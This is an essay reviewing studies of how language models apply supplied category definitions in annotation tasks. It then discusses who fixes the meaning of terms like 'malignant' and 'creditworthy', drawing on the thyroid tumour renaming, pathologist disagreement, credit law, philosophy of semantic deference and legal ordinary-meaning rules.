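Definitions do help with ordinary codebooks. When He and colleagues gave four models only the category names, the mean macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all categories with equal weight, was 0.457. It rose to 0.574 with short definitions and to 0.633 with an enriched codebook containing examples and rules for difficult cases. Many of the rules concern distinctions that the names don't reveal. For example, announcing a hunger strike against the security forces counts as threatening them, carrying one out counts as protesting, and ending one after negotiations counts as yielding.

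Yet when He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in the enriched codebook, leaving every name and definition unchanged, 21.2% of the labels changed. Accuracy on the 312 texts in this test rose only from 0.619 to 0.625, so the new mistakes and the new correct answers nearly cancelled out. The order of the entries doesn't affect what the categories mean, so something other than the definitions decided the labels that changed.

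When Halterman and Keith removed parts of the Pakistan codebook one after another, Mistral-7B did better with only the category names than with the names and one-sentence definitions. Its F1 was 0.53 with the full codebook, 0.20 with names and definitions, and 0.29 with names alone. This is a single model on a single codebook, and both shortened versions also lacked a closing reminder about how to write the answer, which by itself affects the score considerably. Still, adding definitions shouldn't lower the score of a model that uses them properly.

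Developers can also train a model further on texts that people have already labelled. In Halterman and Keith's study, this raised Mistral-7B's F1 on the Pakistan reports from 0.53 to 0.82. Mishra and colleagues tested whether such training makes models better at following definitions and found that it mostly doesn't. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the trained model followed the original pairing more often than before, by 5 to 29 percentage points. It followed moved definitions more often in only one combination, by 2 points, and less often in two. This is to be expected, since every training example followed the original pairing. It is a problem for anyone who revises a definition after training a model on the old labels.

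### The model's own idea of the concept

If a model doesn't take its categories entirely from the supplied definition, it must get them partly from somewhere else. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tried to measure a model's existing idea of a concept, using toxic language, which researchers define in conflicting ways. Some count only attacks on people for traits such as race or religion, while others count any disruptive behaviour in an online game.

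The researchers asked each of nine models to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then used software to score how close each explanation was in meaning to each dataset's definition. The closer the match, the more accurately the model tended to label that dataset when given only the name of the concept. The partial correlation, which removes average differences between datasets, was 0.41 across 54 model-dataset pairs (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62). The match therefore accounts for about a sixth of the remaining variation in accuracy (0.41² ≈ 0.17).

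The correlation stayed positive even when the models had the definition, and it was 0.53 when they also had a few examples. This result is more informative, because a model's own idea of toxicity should stop mattering once a supplied definition has fully replaced it. But the correlation could also arise because more capable models both explain and label toxicity better, since the calculation adjusts for differences between datasets but not between models.

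Casanova and colleagues also examined the errors models made when given only the concept's name. Prompts improved with definitions, examples or automatic refinement corrected just 34.8% of these errors. Errors were less likely to be corrected when the model's stated confidence in its answer was high. Prompting corrected 51.8% of errors made with 60% to 70% confidence and 20.8% of those made with more than 90%.

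The study counts any disagreement with the dataset's labels as an error, and the people who assigned those labels may have strayed from the definition too. The 34.8% is therefore not the rate at which models obey definitions. Models averaged 82.0% accuracy with the correct definition and 82.6% with a definition of hate speech borrowed from a dataset of comments on Fox News stories. Because the wrong definition produced slightly higher accuracy, accuracy against those labels is a poor measure of how well models follow a definition.

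The borrowed definitions changed how the models labelled messages. When a definition required an attack on a group, the share of messages labelled toxic was 7 to 12 percentage points too low. With the broadest definitions, it was 9 to 13 points too high. The models' average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% across all definitions and was highest with one of the narrow, borrowed ones.

Casanova and colleagues call this a calibration failure, but in their discussion they offer a milder reading that seems better. A model may be reporting how sure it is that a message meets the definition it was given, and it can reasonably be very sure of that even when the definition is the wrong one. The instruction's author still gets no warning of the mistake. A model that follows whatever definition it receives defers to that author, and it defers to the experts only if she copied their definition correctly.

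### Changing the definition and keeping the word

A fairer test than swapping names is to keep the name and give the model two definitions that experts use. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for six concepts that each have several conflicting published definitions: protest, assassination, terrorism, hate speech, climate contrarianism and fake news. Three recent models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5, labelled every text "include", "exclude" or "indeterminate" under each definition.

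For two definitions *d* and *d′*, the disagreement rate is

δ(d, d′) = (1 / |U|) × Σ 1[y(u, d) ≠ y(u, d′)]

U is the set of texts the model labelled under both definitions, |U| is the number of those texts, and y(u, d) is the label the model gave text u under definition d. The bracket is 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match. The *definition sensitivity* is the average of δ over all pairs of competing definitions. The *paraphrase floor* is the average of δ over pairs of wordings of the same definition, so it measures how much the labels change when only the wording changes.

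In this invented example, definition A counts any public demonstration by three or more people as a protest, and definition B requires at least 50.

| Report | Definition A | Definition B | Definition A, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 parents outside a school | Include | Exclude | Include |
| 40 nurses on a picket line | Include | Exclude | Include |
| 300 people marching | Include | Include | Include |
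| "A crowd" outside a court | Include | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| A council meeting | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude |

The labels under definitions A and B differ on three of the five reports, so δ is 60%. The labels under the two wordings of A differ on one report, so the paraphrase floor is 20%. Switching definitions therefore changed three times as many labels as rewording A did.

In the real study, definition swaps changed 2.9% to 61.0% of labels, depending on the concept and the model, and paraphrases changed 1.4% to 22.2%. In all eighteen combinations, the swap changed 1.8 to 7.0 times as many labels as the paraphrase. The table gives the figures for two of the models.

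| Concept | Gemma: definition swap | Gemma: paraphrase | Sonnet: definition swap | Sonnet: paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5% | 5.6% | 47.1% | 12.0% |
| Assassination | 53.7% | 11.7% | 48.6% | 12.1% |
| Terrorism | 41.1% | 13.8% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9% | 7.6% | 21.0% | 11.8% |
| Hate speech | 3.4% | 1.6% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Fake news | 17.2% | 9.7% | 61.0% | 22.2% |

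The 61.0% is misleading. The fake news texts were single-sentence claims, and some of the definitions depend on facts about the news outlet that a single sentence doesn't contain. Sonnet received the texts in batches of up to 50 and tended to give a whole batch the same label. Under five of the six fake news prompts, it gave at least 98.8% of the 600 texts the same label. When that label was "exclude" under one definition and "indeterminate" under another, almost all the labels changed, although Sonnet had hardly distinguished between the texts. When Mamaev and colleagues reran one batch with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed. The paraphrase figure of 22.2% has the same cause. Without Sonnet's fake news results, definition swaps changed at most 53.7% of labels and paraphrases at most 15.2%.

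The low figures for hate speech also need careful interpretation, because the models found it in at most 3.3% of the texts under any definition, which left few labels for a new definition to change. The protest and assassination texts were chosen to include many borderline cases, which raises their figures.

A high definition sensitivity shows only that labels changed, but some of the other evidence bears on whether they changed correctly. For an event in which a dozen people asked a school board member to resign, all three models counted the event as a protest under a definition that requires three people. They rejected it under one that requires 50, and cited that minimum. The Crowd Counting Consortium also tightened its definition between 2021 and 2024 by dropping strikes and picket lines. Under the newer edition, Gemma changed 264 labels from "include" to "exclude" and 10 the other way,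 Qwen changed 284 and 8, and Sonnet changed 309 and 14. This is close to the case of pathologists redrawing the boundary of "malignant", except that the prompt stated the new rule and asked the models to apply it.

The same data contain clear lapses. One definition of assassination is identical to another except that it also requires the victim to die, so any text that meets the stricter definition must also meet the looser one. Yet of the texts that the models included under the stricter definition, they included only 90.4% to 95.5% under the looser one. In the protest data, Sonnet moved a net 295 texts from "include" to "exclude" under the stricter 2024 edition, but the total number it labelled as protests fell by only about 55. Roughly 240 other texts must have gone from "indeterminate" to "include", which a stricter rule doesn't explain.

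With no text to label, Gemma correctly answered 48 of 50 questions about what the definitions of protest and assassination required, and Qwen answered 49. So these models can state a definition's requirements almost perfectly and still apply them inconsistently.

### How much of this holds for stronger models?

The most pessimistic findings come from old or small models. Neither Halterman and Keith nor He and colleagues tested a model larger than 12 billion parameters. Mishra and colleagues published in November 2026 but used models released in 2024 or earlier. The nine models Casanova and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, are also well behind current ones. Mamaev and colleagues used newer models and found that definitions matter a good deal.

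Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested even stronger models on 1,244 short, human-written questions whose prompts give a word a new meaning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%. Without the redefinition, both used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so the stated definition almost completely reversed their behaviour. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, followed the new meaning on only 63.0%, so recent models don't necessarily follow a supplied definition reliably.

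Although these questions are as artificial as the swapped codebooks, GPT-6 Astra had almost no trouble with them. This suggests that much of the failure to follow definitions in the swap tests was due to weaknesses in the models tested. But one new meaning in a short question is easier to keep track of than twelve or more definitions and their exceptions, and none of the swap tests above used a model this strong.

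Definitions are harder to follow in real documents. Wu and Xiao asked GPT-5.6 Terra 1,500 multiple-choice questions about commercial contracts that give ordinary words special meanings. One contract, for example, uses "Trademarks" only for the names listed in an exhibit. Supplying the contract's definition raised accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. It corrected 163 of the model's 320 errors but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract that the model didn't have. Some of the remaining errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, which a language model drafted. One of the researchers checked 27 questions from the whole study, most of them chosen because other models had disputed the key, and found that the source clearly supported only 10 of the key's answers.

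The findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Definitions change what current models do, usually in the right direction, and the best models follow a simple, explicit redefinition nearly every time. With long codebooks and real documents, models still make mistakes that the definitions rule out. The models' own ideas of what the terms mean probably cause some of those mistakes, but no study here measures what share. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) also raises the problem that a model's output can change because it interprets a word differently or only because it has adopted a different way of responding. For someone who wants a correct list of patients, this difference matters mainly when a new kind of case turns up.

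### What a written definition leaves out

When a model's label differs from an expert's, the definition may be at fault. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose auditing the codebook before using a model at scale. Software finds the categories where errors cluster, and a researcher reads five to ten of the affected documents to decide whether the model broke a clear rule, the rule was unclear or contradictory, or the human label was wrong. If resolving the case would require a substantive new rule, the researcher leaves the codebook unchanged. Researchers rewrite a definition only when the wording is the problem, and they test the new version on fresh documents.

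Tai and Li tested this on the Pakistan codebook with Llama-3.3-70B. The model misclassified 30% of the "other" reports as "assassination". The codebook defines assassination as deliberate targeting, but a clarification extends it to cases where "a body is found with bullet wounds" or signs of torture. The model was arguably following the clarification. Tai and Li rewrote it to require evidence that someone had singled out the victim, and they stated what qualifies a report as "other". On fresh documents, the F1 for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. The new wording also helped Gemma 4 31B.

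They did not reword another weak category, because people had given different labels to near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses. No rewording could make a model match both labels.

Revising a definition to suit one model can make another perform worse. In a second codebook, about how politicians claim or share credit for European summits, Tai and Li revised the entry for shared credit to suit Gemma. This raised Gemma's F1 for the category by 0.044 and lowered Llama's by 0.029.

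People also have trouble applying the same codebook. Tai and Li report that the original coders, after several rounds of training, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Independent coders working from the published codebook reached about 0.43. The trained coders had probably agreed on many category boundaries in discussion without writing them down. Pathologists likewise learn to recognise invasive cells over years at a microscope, so pasting their definition of "malignant" into an instruction gives the model only part of what they know.

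Halterman and Keith (2026), in *What is a protest anyway?*, argue that working out what a category means is still a first-order concern when models do the classifying. A human annotator given a vague definition of "protest" is likely to ask whether strikes count, while a model can label every document without asking.

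## Who settles what "malignant" and "creditworthy" mean, and what if experts disagree?

To put an expert definition into an instruction, you first have to find one. This looks easy for "malignant", because pathologists have a criterion and apply it to tissue they can see. It is less clear who the experts on "creditworthy" are. Lenders, legislators and people who lend money to relatives all use the word, and no physical examination can show which of them is right.

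### Invasive, deadly or just dangerous

Pathologists call a tumour malignant if it invades nearby tissue or if its cells can spread to distant parts of the body (metastasis). A benign tumour may grow large, but it stays within its boundary. Malignant tumours kill far more people than benign ones, though a tumour can be malignant without being likely to kill anyone.

Basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, is the standard example. *Basal cell skin cancer with metastasis to subcutaneous fat* classes it as malignant and reports about 4 million new cases a year worldwide, with spread to other parts of the body in at most 0.55% of cases. According to *Association of the Depth of Invasion With Recurrence Rates*, the tumour does harm by invading and destroying nearby tissue, mostly on the head and neck, and deaths are becoming exceedingly rare. The woman in the hospital records with a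 small cancer on her nose probably has this type.

The man with the tumour on his brainstem might have a meningioma, which grows from the membranes around the brain and is usually benign. It can still kill him, because the skull leaves it little room to grow without pressing on the brainstem, which controls breathing.

Doctors also use "malignant" for conditions unrelated to tumours. Malignant hyperthermia is a reaction to certain anaesthetics in people with an inherited susceptibility. Their muscles burn energy uncontrollably, their temperature climbs, and they may die without quick treatment. Malignant hypertension is blood pressure high enough to damage organs. In both names the word means something close to what the first reader took it to mean, so her idea of malignancy isn't just a layperson's mistake. Doctors use "malignant" in more than one sense, as chemists do "water". The hospital's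 instruction mentions "tumours", so the pathologists' criterion applies, but a request for "patients with malignant conditions" could be read in either sense.

### The carcinoma that lost its name

Pathologists have not always followed the invasion criterion. For decades they diagnosed one common thyroid tumour, the encapsulated follicular variant of papillary thyroid carcinoma, as cancer if its cell nuclei looked like those of papillary cancer, even when it sat inside a capsule and had invaded nothing. Most patients received the treatment for ordinary thyroid cancer.

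In *Nomenclature Revision for Encapsulated Follicular Variant of Papillary Thyroid Carcinoma*, Nikiforov, Seethala and colleagues (2016) considered whether non-invasive tumours of this type should be called carcinomas. Twenty-four thyroid pathologists from seven countries examined digitised slides without knowing the patients' outcomes. They discussed the difficult cases in weekly teleconferences for eight weeks, then met in Boston. They agreed that 109 of the tumours were non-invasive. All 109 patients were alive with no evidence of disease after 10 to 26 years, although 67 had had only part of the thyroid removed and none had received radioactive iodine. Among 101 patients whose tumours had invaded the capsule or blood vessels, 12 had an adverse outcome and two died of the disease.

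The panel renamed the non-invasive tumour "noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features", or NIFTP. The new name replaces "carcinoma" with "neoplasm", which means only a new growth. Nikiforov and colleagues estimated that the change would affect more than 45,000 patients a year.

The perfect record of those 109 patients is weaker evidence than it looks, because patients were eligible only if they had at least ten years of follow-up and had not received radioactive iodine. These rules excluded anyone who died of the tumour within ten years, and might well have excluded patients who were given the iodine because their tumour came back. The earlier literature that the panel reviewed provides better support. Only 2 of its 352 well-documented non-invasive tumours recurred, one of them after incomplete surgery.

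Did the panel discover that these tumours had never been cancers, or did it decide to stop calling them cancers? Putnam's account of gold suggests discovery. On that account, doctors who told a patient in 2005 that she had thyroid carcinoma were wrong, just as Archimedes would have been wrong to call a piece of fool's gold "gold". The follow-up data fit this reading because they describe how the tumours behave. But no finding about tumours can determine how small a risk must be before the word "cancer" stops applying. The panel also had practical reasons for the change. It wanted to spare patients the psychological burden of a cancer diagnosis, the complications of unnecessary surgery and the cost of treatment. It included a psychiatrist and a thyroid cancer survivor, and it looked for words that would translate well. *The fascinating history of papillary thyroid carcinoma nuclei* traces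 the worry that the label was harming patients back to the early 2000s.

The renaming therefore seems to have been partly a discovery and partly a decision. This complicates the proposed test of semantic deference in which pathologists change their criterion without learning anything new about tumours, because real revisions may rarely separate decisions from discoveries.

The panel's boundary has also changed since. The 2016 criteria allowed a NIFTP to contain under 1% of papillae, the finger-like growths typical of papillary cancer. In their review, *Non‐Invasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm With Papillary‐Like Nuclear Features (NIFTPs)*, Wu and Hou (2025) report that most follow-up studies found no tumour-related harm, but that in two studies 6% of patients whose tumours met the criteria had adverse outcomes, including spread to lymph nodes and beyond. In 2018 the criteria changed to allow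 no well-formed papillae. According to *Preoperative assessment of NIFTP clinicopathological characteristics and its impact on avoiding overtreatment*, further studies found no spread in tumours with under 1% of papillae, and the World Health Organization returned to the 1% rule in its 2022 classification. A tumour with 0.5% of papillae could therefore have qualified as a NIFTP in 2017, but not in 2019, and then again in 2023.

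Old records keep their original terms when diagnostic criteria change. *Validating the 2022 WHO classification in thyroid carcinomas* reports that when pathologists re-examined 253 thyroid tumours first classified under the WHO's 2004 scheme, they moved 28 (11%) out of the cancer category. *Synchronous Differentiated Thyroid Carcinoma in Non-Invasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm* used a registry of patients whose tumours a second pathologist had classed as NIFTP. For 491 of these patients (41%), the stored report didn't mention NIFTP and kept the original terminology, most often "follicular-variant papillary carcinoma". A search of those reports for "carcinoma" would return many tumours that pathologists no longer call carcinomas.

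The current classification also includes thyroid tumours that are neither benign nor malignant. *Thyroid Cancer* describes NIFTP and two related diagnoses as "low-risk neoplasms", intermediate between the two. If an instruction says to divide thyroid tumours into benign and malignant, neither category is correct for these.

### Where pathologists disagree

Even with a settled criterion, pathologists could still disagree about individual slides. The evidence review *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* highlights a large American study, published in 2015 by Elmore and colleagues, in which 115 practising pathologists each examined 60 breast biopsies from a set of 240. A panel of three experienced specialists supplied the reference diagnoses. The categories ranged from benign, through atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer) and ductal carcinoma in situ, or DCIS (cells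 that look cancerous but remain inside the milk ducts), to invasive cancer. Overall, 75.3% of the pathologists' diagnoses matched the panel's.

| Panel's diagnosis | Same diagnosis | More serious diagnosis | Less serious diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

Pathologists agreed very well about invasive cancer, so the meaning of "malignant" is fairly settled when the criterion is invasion. They disagreed mostly about atypia. The study probably overstates the disagreement in everyday practice, because it deliberately included many difficult cases, showed only one slide of each, and didn't let pathologists ask for a second opinion. But all three panel members agreed on only 75% of the cases before discussing them, and Elmore and colleagues had no evidence that the panel's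 diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes any better than the other pathologists' did.

DCIS raises a different difficulty, since two pathologists who agree about everything on the slide could still disagree about whether it belongs on a list of malignant tumours. One might leave it out because the cells have not left the ducts and so don't meet the invasion criterion, while the other might include it because its name says it is a carcinoma, which is a cancer.

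In a later study, the disagreement was partly about what counts as evidence. El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, asked 13 British and Irish breast specialists whether atypia was present in ten biopsies that a local group had failed to agree on. The specialists' overall agreement was 64.1%, or 0.22 after correcting for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They split seven to six on two of the ten cases. Breast cells normally line up in a consistent direction, which is called polarity. Some specialists took a loss of polarity as a sign of atypia, while others took it as a sign that atypia was absent.

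After two meetings to discuss the cases, agreement rose to 77.2%, though fewer specialists took part in the second round. A case that had split them nine to four became unanimous. The discussion may have brought out good reasons, or the less confident members may have yielded to the more confident, but we can't tell which from the figures. The diagnosis affects what happens to the patient next. Under the British screening guidelines, a woman without atypia returns to routine screening, while a woman with the kind of atypia in question has another procedure to remove more tissue and, if that tissue is benign, a mammogram every year for five years.

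A milder label can lead to more invasive treatment. *Preneoplastic Low-Risk Mammary Ductal Lesions* describes growths on the border between atypia and DCIS. The WHO recommends the more cautious label, atypia bordering on DCIS, and surgeons then remove the growth. If the pathologist called it low-risk DCIS instead, the patient could join a trial that monitors such growths without surgery. One of these trials, COMET, changed its rules to admit the borderline cases.

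These disagreements are narrow, and pathologists treat them as problems to solve, so they do not show that "malignant" means whatever each pathologist likes. But they cast doubt on the idea that a hidden fact always settles the boundary. Elmore and colleagues describe breast tissue as varying continuously from benign to malignant, with diagnostic categories imposed on it. If so, experts facing a case near a boundary may have nothing more to discover, and the community needs them to draw a line and apply it consistently.

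### A cautious nurse and a valuable house

In everyday use, "creditworthy" describes someone who can be trusted with money and pays what she owes. A lender uses it to predict, roughly, that an applicant will probably repay a particular loan on time. The word doesn't name a natural kind, so nothing comparable to the tumour's later behaviour could show that everyone had misapplied it.

A person can be creditworthy in one of these senses but not the other. A nurse who has never borrowed anything and always pays her rent is trustworthy with money, but a lender may have too little history to judge whether she will repay. A careless man with a large, secure salary may be a very good prospect for a lender. The lender's sense also depends on the loan. The nurse might be creditworthy for £2,000 but not for £500,000, although her character is the same.

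Lenders may care about something other than repayment. Cappelen and Dever imagine a bank that first trains a program to approve loans unlikely to end in default, and later retrains it to approve loans that improve the bank's overall financial health. The program's "yes" may then no longer mean that an applicant is likely to repay. A customer who pays off her loan early earns the bank little interest, while one who often pays late and pays the penalties may earn it more. If "creditworthy" meant "good for the bank", the second customer might be more creditworthy than the first, which few borrowers would accept.

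American law restricts how lenders judge creditworthiness but, in effect, leaves them to decide what it means. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs reports on a consumer's "credit worthiness" without defining the term. It lists character and general reputation separately, which suggests that Congress did not equate creditworthiness with good character. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, religion, sex and marital status, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance. Regulation B, which implements that Act, circularly defines a "pertinent element of creditworthiness" as information with a demonstrable relationship to a determination of creditworthiness.

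The European Union's Mortgage Credit Directive of 2014 is more specific. It defines a creditworthiness assessment as an evaluation of the prospect that the borrower will meet the obligations under the loan. The lender may not rely mainly on the house being worth more than the loan, or on its price rising, unless the loan is for building or renovating the house. Under this definition, a man with no income who borrows £100,000 against a £300,000 house isn't creditworthy, even though the loan is fairly safe for the bank because it can sell the house.

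Member states must apply their national rules under the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which covers most other consumer loans, from 20 November 2026. The directive requires lenders to assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest, to prevent irresponsible lending and over-indebtedness. Lenders must use information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, but may not use information from social networks or certain sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or religion. SmartCredit, the imaginary scoring program, would break this rule because it reads applicants' social media.

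A cancer diagnosis may well make missed payments more likely, but a lender bound by the directive can't consider it. One view is that the law only limits the evidence, so the applicant may be a poor prospect whom the lender has to treat as a good one, just as a defendant whose confession is excluded may still be guilty. Another view is that "creditworthy" in a legal context means having passed a lawful assessment, much as "convicted" means found guilty by a court. A model asked to list a bank's creditworthy applicants could produce a different list under each view, even if nobody disputed the applicants' finances.

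### Knowledge or power?

Pathologists seem to have authority over "malignant" because they know about tumours, whereas a legislature's authority over a legal term rests on its power. Engelhardt uses this difference in *Ideal DoLLs as Ideology* (2019) to criticise the whole tradition of the division of linguistic labour (the "DoLL" of the title). Engelhardt argues that Putnam, Burge and their successors assume that people defer to those who know more, and so overlook deference based on power.

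The simplest example is "fruit". In 1893 the US Supreme Court decided that tomatoes were vegetables for the purposes of import tax, though botanists class them as fruits. European Union law counts carrots as fruit for some purposes. Engelhardt argues that tax officials would have followed the court even if dozens of experts had argued persuasively for taxing tomatoes as fruit and lobbyists had bribed the justices. The court's power to settle what legally counts as "fruit" therefore came from its position, not its knowledge.

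Engelhardt then extends the argument to ordinary speech. If a community's norms make it appropriate for one group to correct everyone else's use of a word, the community defers to that group about the word. In societies shaped by patriarchy and white supremacy, such norms favour men over women and white people over others, for nearly all words. Engelhardt's evidence is that men often explain things to women who know more about them, and white people often explain racism to others who know more about it. Engelhardt concludes that dominant speakers, who may have no special knowledge of a subject, help determine what words mean.

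The legal example succeeds, and it matters for "creditworthy". The broader argument is weaker because it uses "appropriate" in two senses. In the first step, an appropriate correction is one that the other person *ought* to accept, whether or not she does. The evidence for the second step shows only that men feel entitled to make corrections and often get away with it. In one of Engelhardt's examples, a man with no medical training corrects a gynaecologist about the word "vulva". He is wrong, and people who call this "mansplaining" are pointing out that she has no reason to accept the correction. Engelhardt also allows that one norm can override another, and agrees that a doctor's corrections about "arthritis" rest on knowledge, so a norm of listening to pathologists could override a general norm of listening to powerful men.

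Burge's own reply, which Engelhardt quotes, is that the most competent speakers have their influence through persuasion that is "subject to dispute and cognitive checks". The thyroid panel illustrates this, since its members had to persuade one another and later studies could prove them wrong. But those checks work only if people with contrary evidence are heard. Engelhardt discusses the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's account of the word "race", whose meaning ordinary speakers in the nineteenth century increasingly left to doctors and anatomists. Those men were the recognised experts, but Appiah concludes that the races they described did not exist. Engelhardt objects that Appiah doesn't ask how white supremacy shaped the deference itself. The objection is fair, and it requires only that power can affect who gets recognised as an expert.

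Which experts are relevant depends on what the word is for. If it classifies things by how they behave, the best candidates are people who can predict that behaviour and whose predictions others can prove wrong. This favours pathologists on whether a tumour will spread, and lenders' statisticians on whether a borrower will default. But skill at prediction doesn't give either group sole authority over where to draw the line. The thyroid panel had some reason to include a psychiatrist and a patient, who know things about living with a cancer diagnosis that pathologists can't see under a microscope. If a word assigns legal rights or duties, the relevant authority is whoever may lawfully assign them, even if that body reasons badly.

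Lenders are an awkward case because they have both knowledge and power. They know a lot about who defaults, which is a reason for epistemic deference. But an applicant has to go along with the bank's sense of "creditworthy" mainly because the bank has the money. She can accept its figures on default and still say, without misunderstanding the word, that someone who has always paid her debts is creditworthy.

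### Could an AI system become the expert?

Cappelen and Dever suggest that the experts who fix meanings need not be human. Externalists already hold that what a speaker's word means can depend on experts she has never met. If artificial systems can have meaningful states, as Cappelen and Dever argue, then some of those experts could be artificial. They think this step "isn't that radical" for anyone who accepts Putnam's view.

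To settle what "malignant" means, an AI system would need people to treat its classifications as the standard for their own, as well as having meaningful states. Novelists have meaningful states, but people don't defer to them on where the boundary of "malignant" lies. Engelhardt makes the related point about people that botanists' ability to tell elms from beeches doesn't fix the extension of "elm" unless the community defers to them.

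High accuracy doesn't show that a model settles what a word like "malignant" means. *Factors associated with interobserver variation amongst pathologists* reviews studies of endometrial hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the womb's lining. Agreement on the precancerous form ranged from 7.1% to 98.1% across six studies. In one of them, a deep learning model correctly diagnosed 99.8% of these cases and outperformed the pathologists. But someone has to decide which diagnoses are correct before accuracy can be measured. As long as pathologists do that, the model's high score shows that it follows their standard well. It would become an authority on the word only if people took its disagreement with pathologists about a new kind of case to show that the pathologists had misapplied the word.

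If every bank used the same program to assess borrowers, loan officers might come to use "creditworthy" for whomever it approves, with no easy way to find out that it was wrong. A person refused a loan never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid it, so the bank sees the program's mistakes among the people it accepted and hardly any among those it rejected. The meaning of "malignant" is probably less likely to shift in this way. Whether a tumour spreads doesn't depend on what a program called it, so patients' outcomes can expose a bad classification.

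Cappelen and Dever are themselves uneasy about a program that revises its own goals. They compare it to a financial adviser who, when asked what he looks for in an application, says only that he looks for loans that will help the bank. He must be detecting some more specific feature that he hasn't named. If a program changes both the feature it detects and the way it scores its own success, its programmers may no longer know what its verdicts mean. A community could perhaps defer to such a program, as Putnam deferred to botanists about elms. But Burge's checks apply to botanists because a botanist can say what distinguishes an elm and other botanists can dispute it. The 2023 directive gives consumers in the European Union some protection. When a lender assesses them automatically, they can ask for an explanation, give their own view and have a person review the decision.

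### When model output becomes usage

An AI system could also affect a word's meaning even if nobody regards the system as an expert. People read what models write, copy some of it and pick up its phrasing. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) call this return of machine wording to human usage "recursive semantic normalization".

Liapis and Panagopoulos collect estimates of how much text language models already influence. Models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and by late that year had helped to write up to 24% of the text of corporate press releases. A study of unscripted speech found that words typical of model output had become more common since ChatGPT's release. They point out that these findings concern who produces text and which words people choose, and don't yet show that any word has changed its meaning.

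For a model to change how a term is used, they argue, people have to adopt its wording and keep using it. Drafts that nobody uses have no effect, however many there are, but one sentence in a hospital's standard letter may reach every patient for ten years. Usage also has to end up different from what it would have been without the model. When many organisations use the same few models, the wording they borrow pushes usage in the same direction, while the innovations of individual speakers are scattered.

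Small effects can then accumulate. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of the uses of "malignant" in patient leaflets mean "deadly", that the figure for a popular model is 40%, and that each year text drafted by the model replaces 5% of the leaflets at random. After *t* years the share of uses that mean "deadly" is

0.40 − 0.30 × 0.95^t

This gives 11.5% after one year, a change nobody would notice, and about 22% after ten. The calculation assumes that the model stays the same and that no doctor corrects the leaflets. If later models also learned from the leaflets, the model's own share could change too.

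Frequent use still isn't a norm. Liapis and Panagopoulos give machine output no authority of its own, and they say one sign that a pattern has become a norm is that people treat departures from it as errors. If patients began telling pathologists that a harmless skin cancer can't be malignant, and others agreed, the ordinary sense would have become a rival standard. The pathologists' sense would probably survive, because their training, slides and treatment decisions depend on it. Outside the law, less depends on a fixed meaning of "creditworthy", so repeated wording in loan letters could change it more easily.

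The feedback also weakens one way of finding out what a word ordinarily means. If people have learned part of their usage from models, a model's agreement with the public is no longer independent evidence that the model has understood them.

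## How do courts choose between the technical and the ordinary sense?

Judges have long had to choose between technical and ordinary senses, because a dispute over a statute or a contract often depends on the meaning of one word. Suppose the hospital hires a data company to supply "all records of malignant tumours", the company leaves out the small skin cancers, and the hospital refuses to pay. A judge has to decide what "malignant" meant in that contract and give reasons. American courts have fairly explicit rules for this, but judges who accept the same rules sometimes reach opposite answers.

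### The presumption of ordinary meaning

A judge reading a statute presumes that its words have their ordinary meaning. Mouritsen, in *Ordinary meaning in common law legal interpretation*, quotes a legal dictionary's definition, on which a court finds this meaning without consulting outside evidence of what the author intended. The exception is for *terms of art*, words with a settled technical meaning. McGinnis and Rappaport (2024), in *What Is Original Public Meaning?*, quote a well-known version of the exception by Justice Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner. Readers should expect a specialised meaning where a text deals with a scientific or technical subject, and a legal meaning where it deals with the law. Put as a procedure, the rule is roughly this:

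1. If the statute defines the word, apply the definition.
2. If it doesn't, presume that the word has its ordinary meaning.
3. Look for signs of a technical meaning in the statute's subject, the surrounding words and the word's history in earlier law.
4. If the signs are strong enough, apply the technical meaning instead.

No rule fixes how strong the signs must be, so judges who follow the same procedure can still disagree about which sense applies. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2023), in *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People*, give the example of *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money, and the Court had to decide whether he had exceeded his authorised "access" to the database. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, read "access" as a technical computing term and found for the officer. Justice Clarence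 Thomas and two colleagues preferred the ordinary meaning and would have upheld his conviction.

Some terms of art, such as "habeas corpus" in law and "sarcoidosis" in medicine, don't raise this problem because they have no ordinary sense. The difficult words are those also used outside the law, such as "intent", "reasonable" and "tribunal".

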